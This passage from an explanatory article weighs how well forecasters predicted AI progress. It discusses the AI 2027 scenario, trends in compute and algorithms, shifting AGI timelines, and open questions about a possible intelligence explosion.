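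This is reasonable for events that continue the trends of 2025, such as better coding agents, but much less so for the explosion itself. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 depended on what customers would pay, while an explosion depends on whether AI research can keep accelerating once AI does all of it. A company could match the scenario's revenue exactly even if r, the returns to research effort, were below 1.

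Defenders of detailed scenarios can accept that some details will be wrong. If each of ten details has an 80 per cent chance of being right, eight will be right on average, however they are correlated. Lifland says that a concrete scenario gives critics something specific to disagree with. Writing one can also expose assumptions that a general argument leaves out. The group tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, but could not find political assumptions that made such a long slowdown seem realistic. Someone who wrote only that governments slow down until alignment is solved might not have noticed this difficulty.

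The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is equally detailed, but it should not be graded this way because the group describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

### What forecasters have been able to predict

Forecasters who expected AI to keep improving quickly have been right about the direction, but almost any optimistic forecast would have been. Predicting a steady trend is harder, and forecasts of inputs such as computing power have the best record. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. They consider growth in computing power fairly predictable, but think it is much harder to predict what capabilities it will bring.

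A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, made before she joined METR, went wrong for a similar reason. In a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Alexander found that she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power that would buy. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. Her figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

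Capability trends are also useful only while the growth rate stays the same. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. Over two years, the old rate gives an 11-fold increase and the new one a 64-fold increase. Extrapolation works worst for an intelligence explosion, the event people most want to predict, because an explosion would change the growth rate again.

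Expert forecasts of dates have a poor record, with some too early and others too late, and recent estimates have been unstable. Many forecasters moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Wiblin was finishing a video about why timelines had lengthened when forecasters began to shorten them again.

Forecasters have predicted the order of technical milestones more accurately than their dates. Both *AI 2027* and most of Field and colleagues' participants predicted that automation would reach programming before the rest of AI research, and so far it has. Predictions about how governments and the public would respond have been less reliable.

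How AI would improve has been harder to predict. In October 2025, many commentators thought that useful AI agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to AI agents. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any of these advances, and the companies had simply used more data and computing power. People who had correctly identified a weakness in the models were wrong about what it would take to overcome it.

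No forecast of how an intelligence explosion would work has been tested, because AI has not yet taken over AI research. Wiblin lists four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it decades later: how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current training methods leave out something essential, how much practice at coding improves other abilities, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. Good grades for predictions about 2025 do not settle any of these questions. In February, the AI Futures Project guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.
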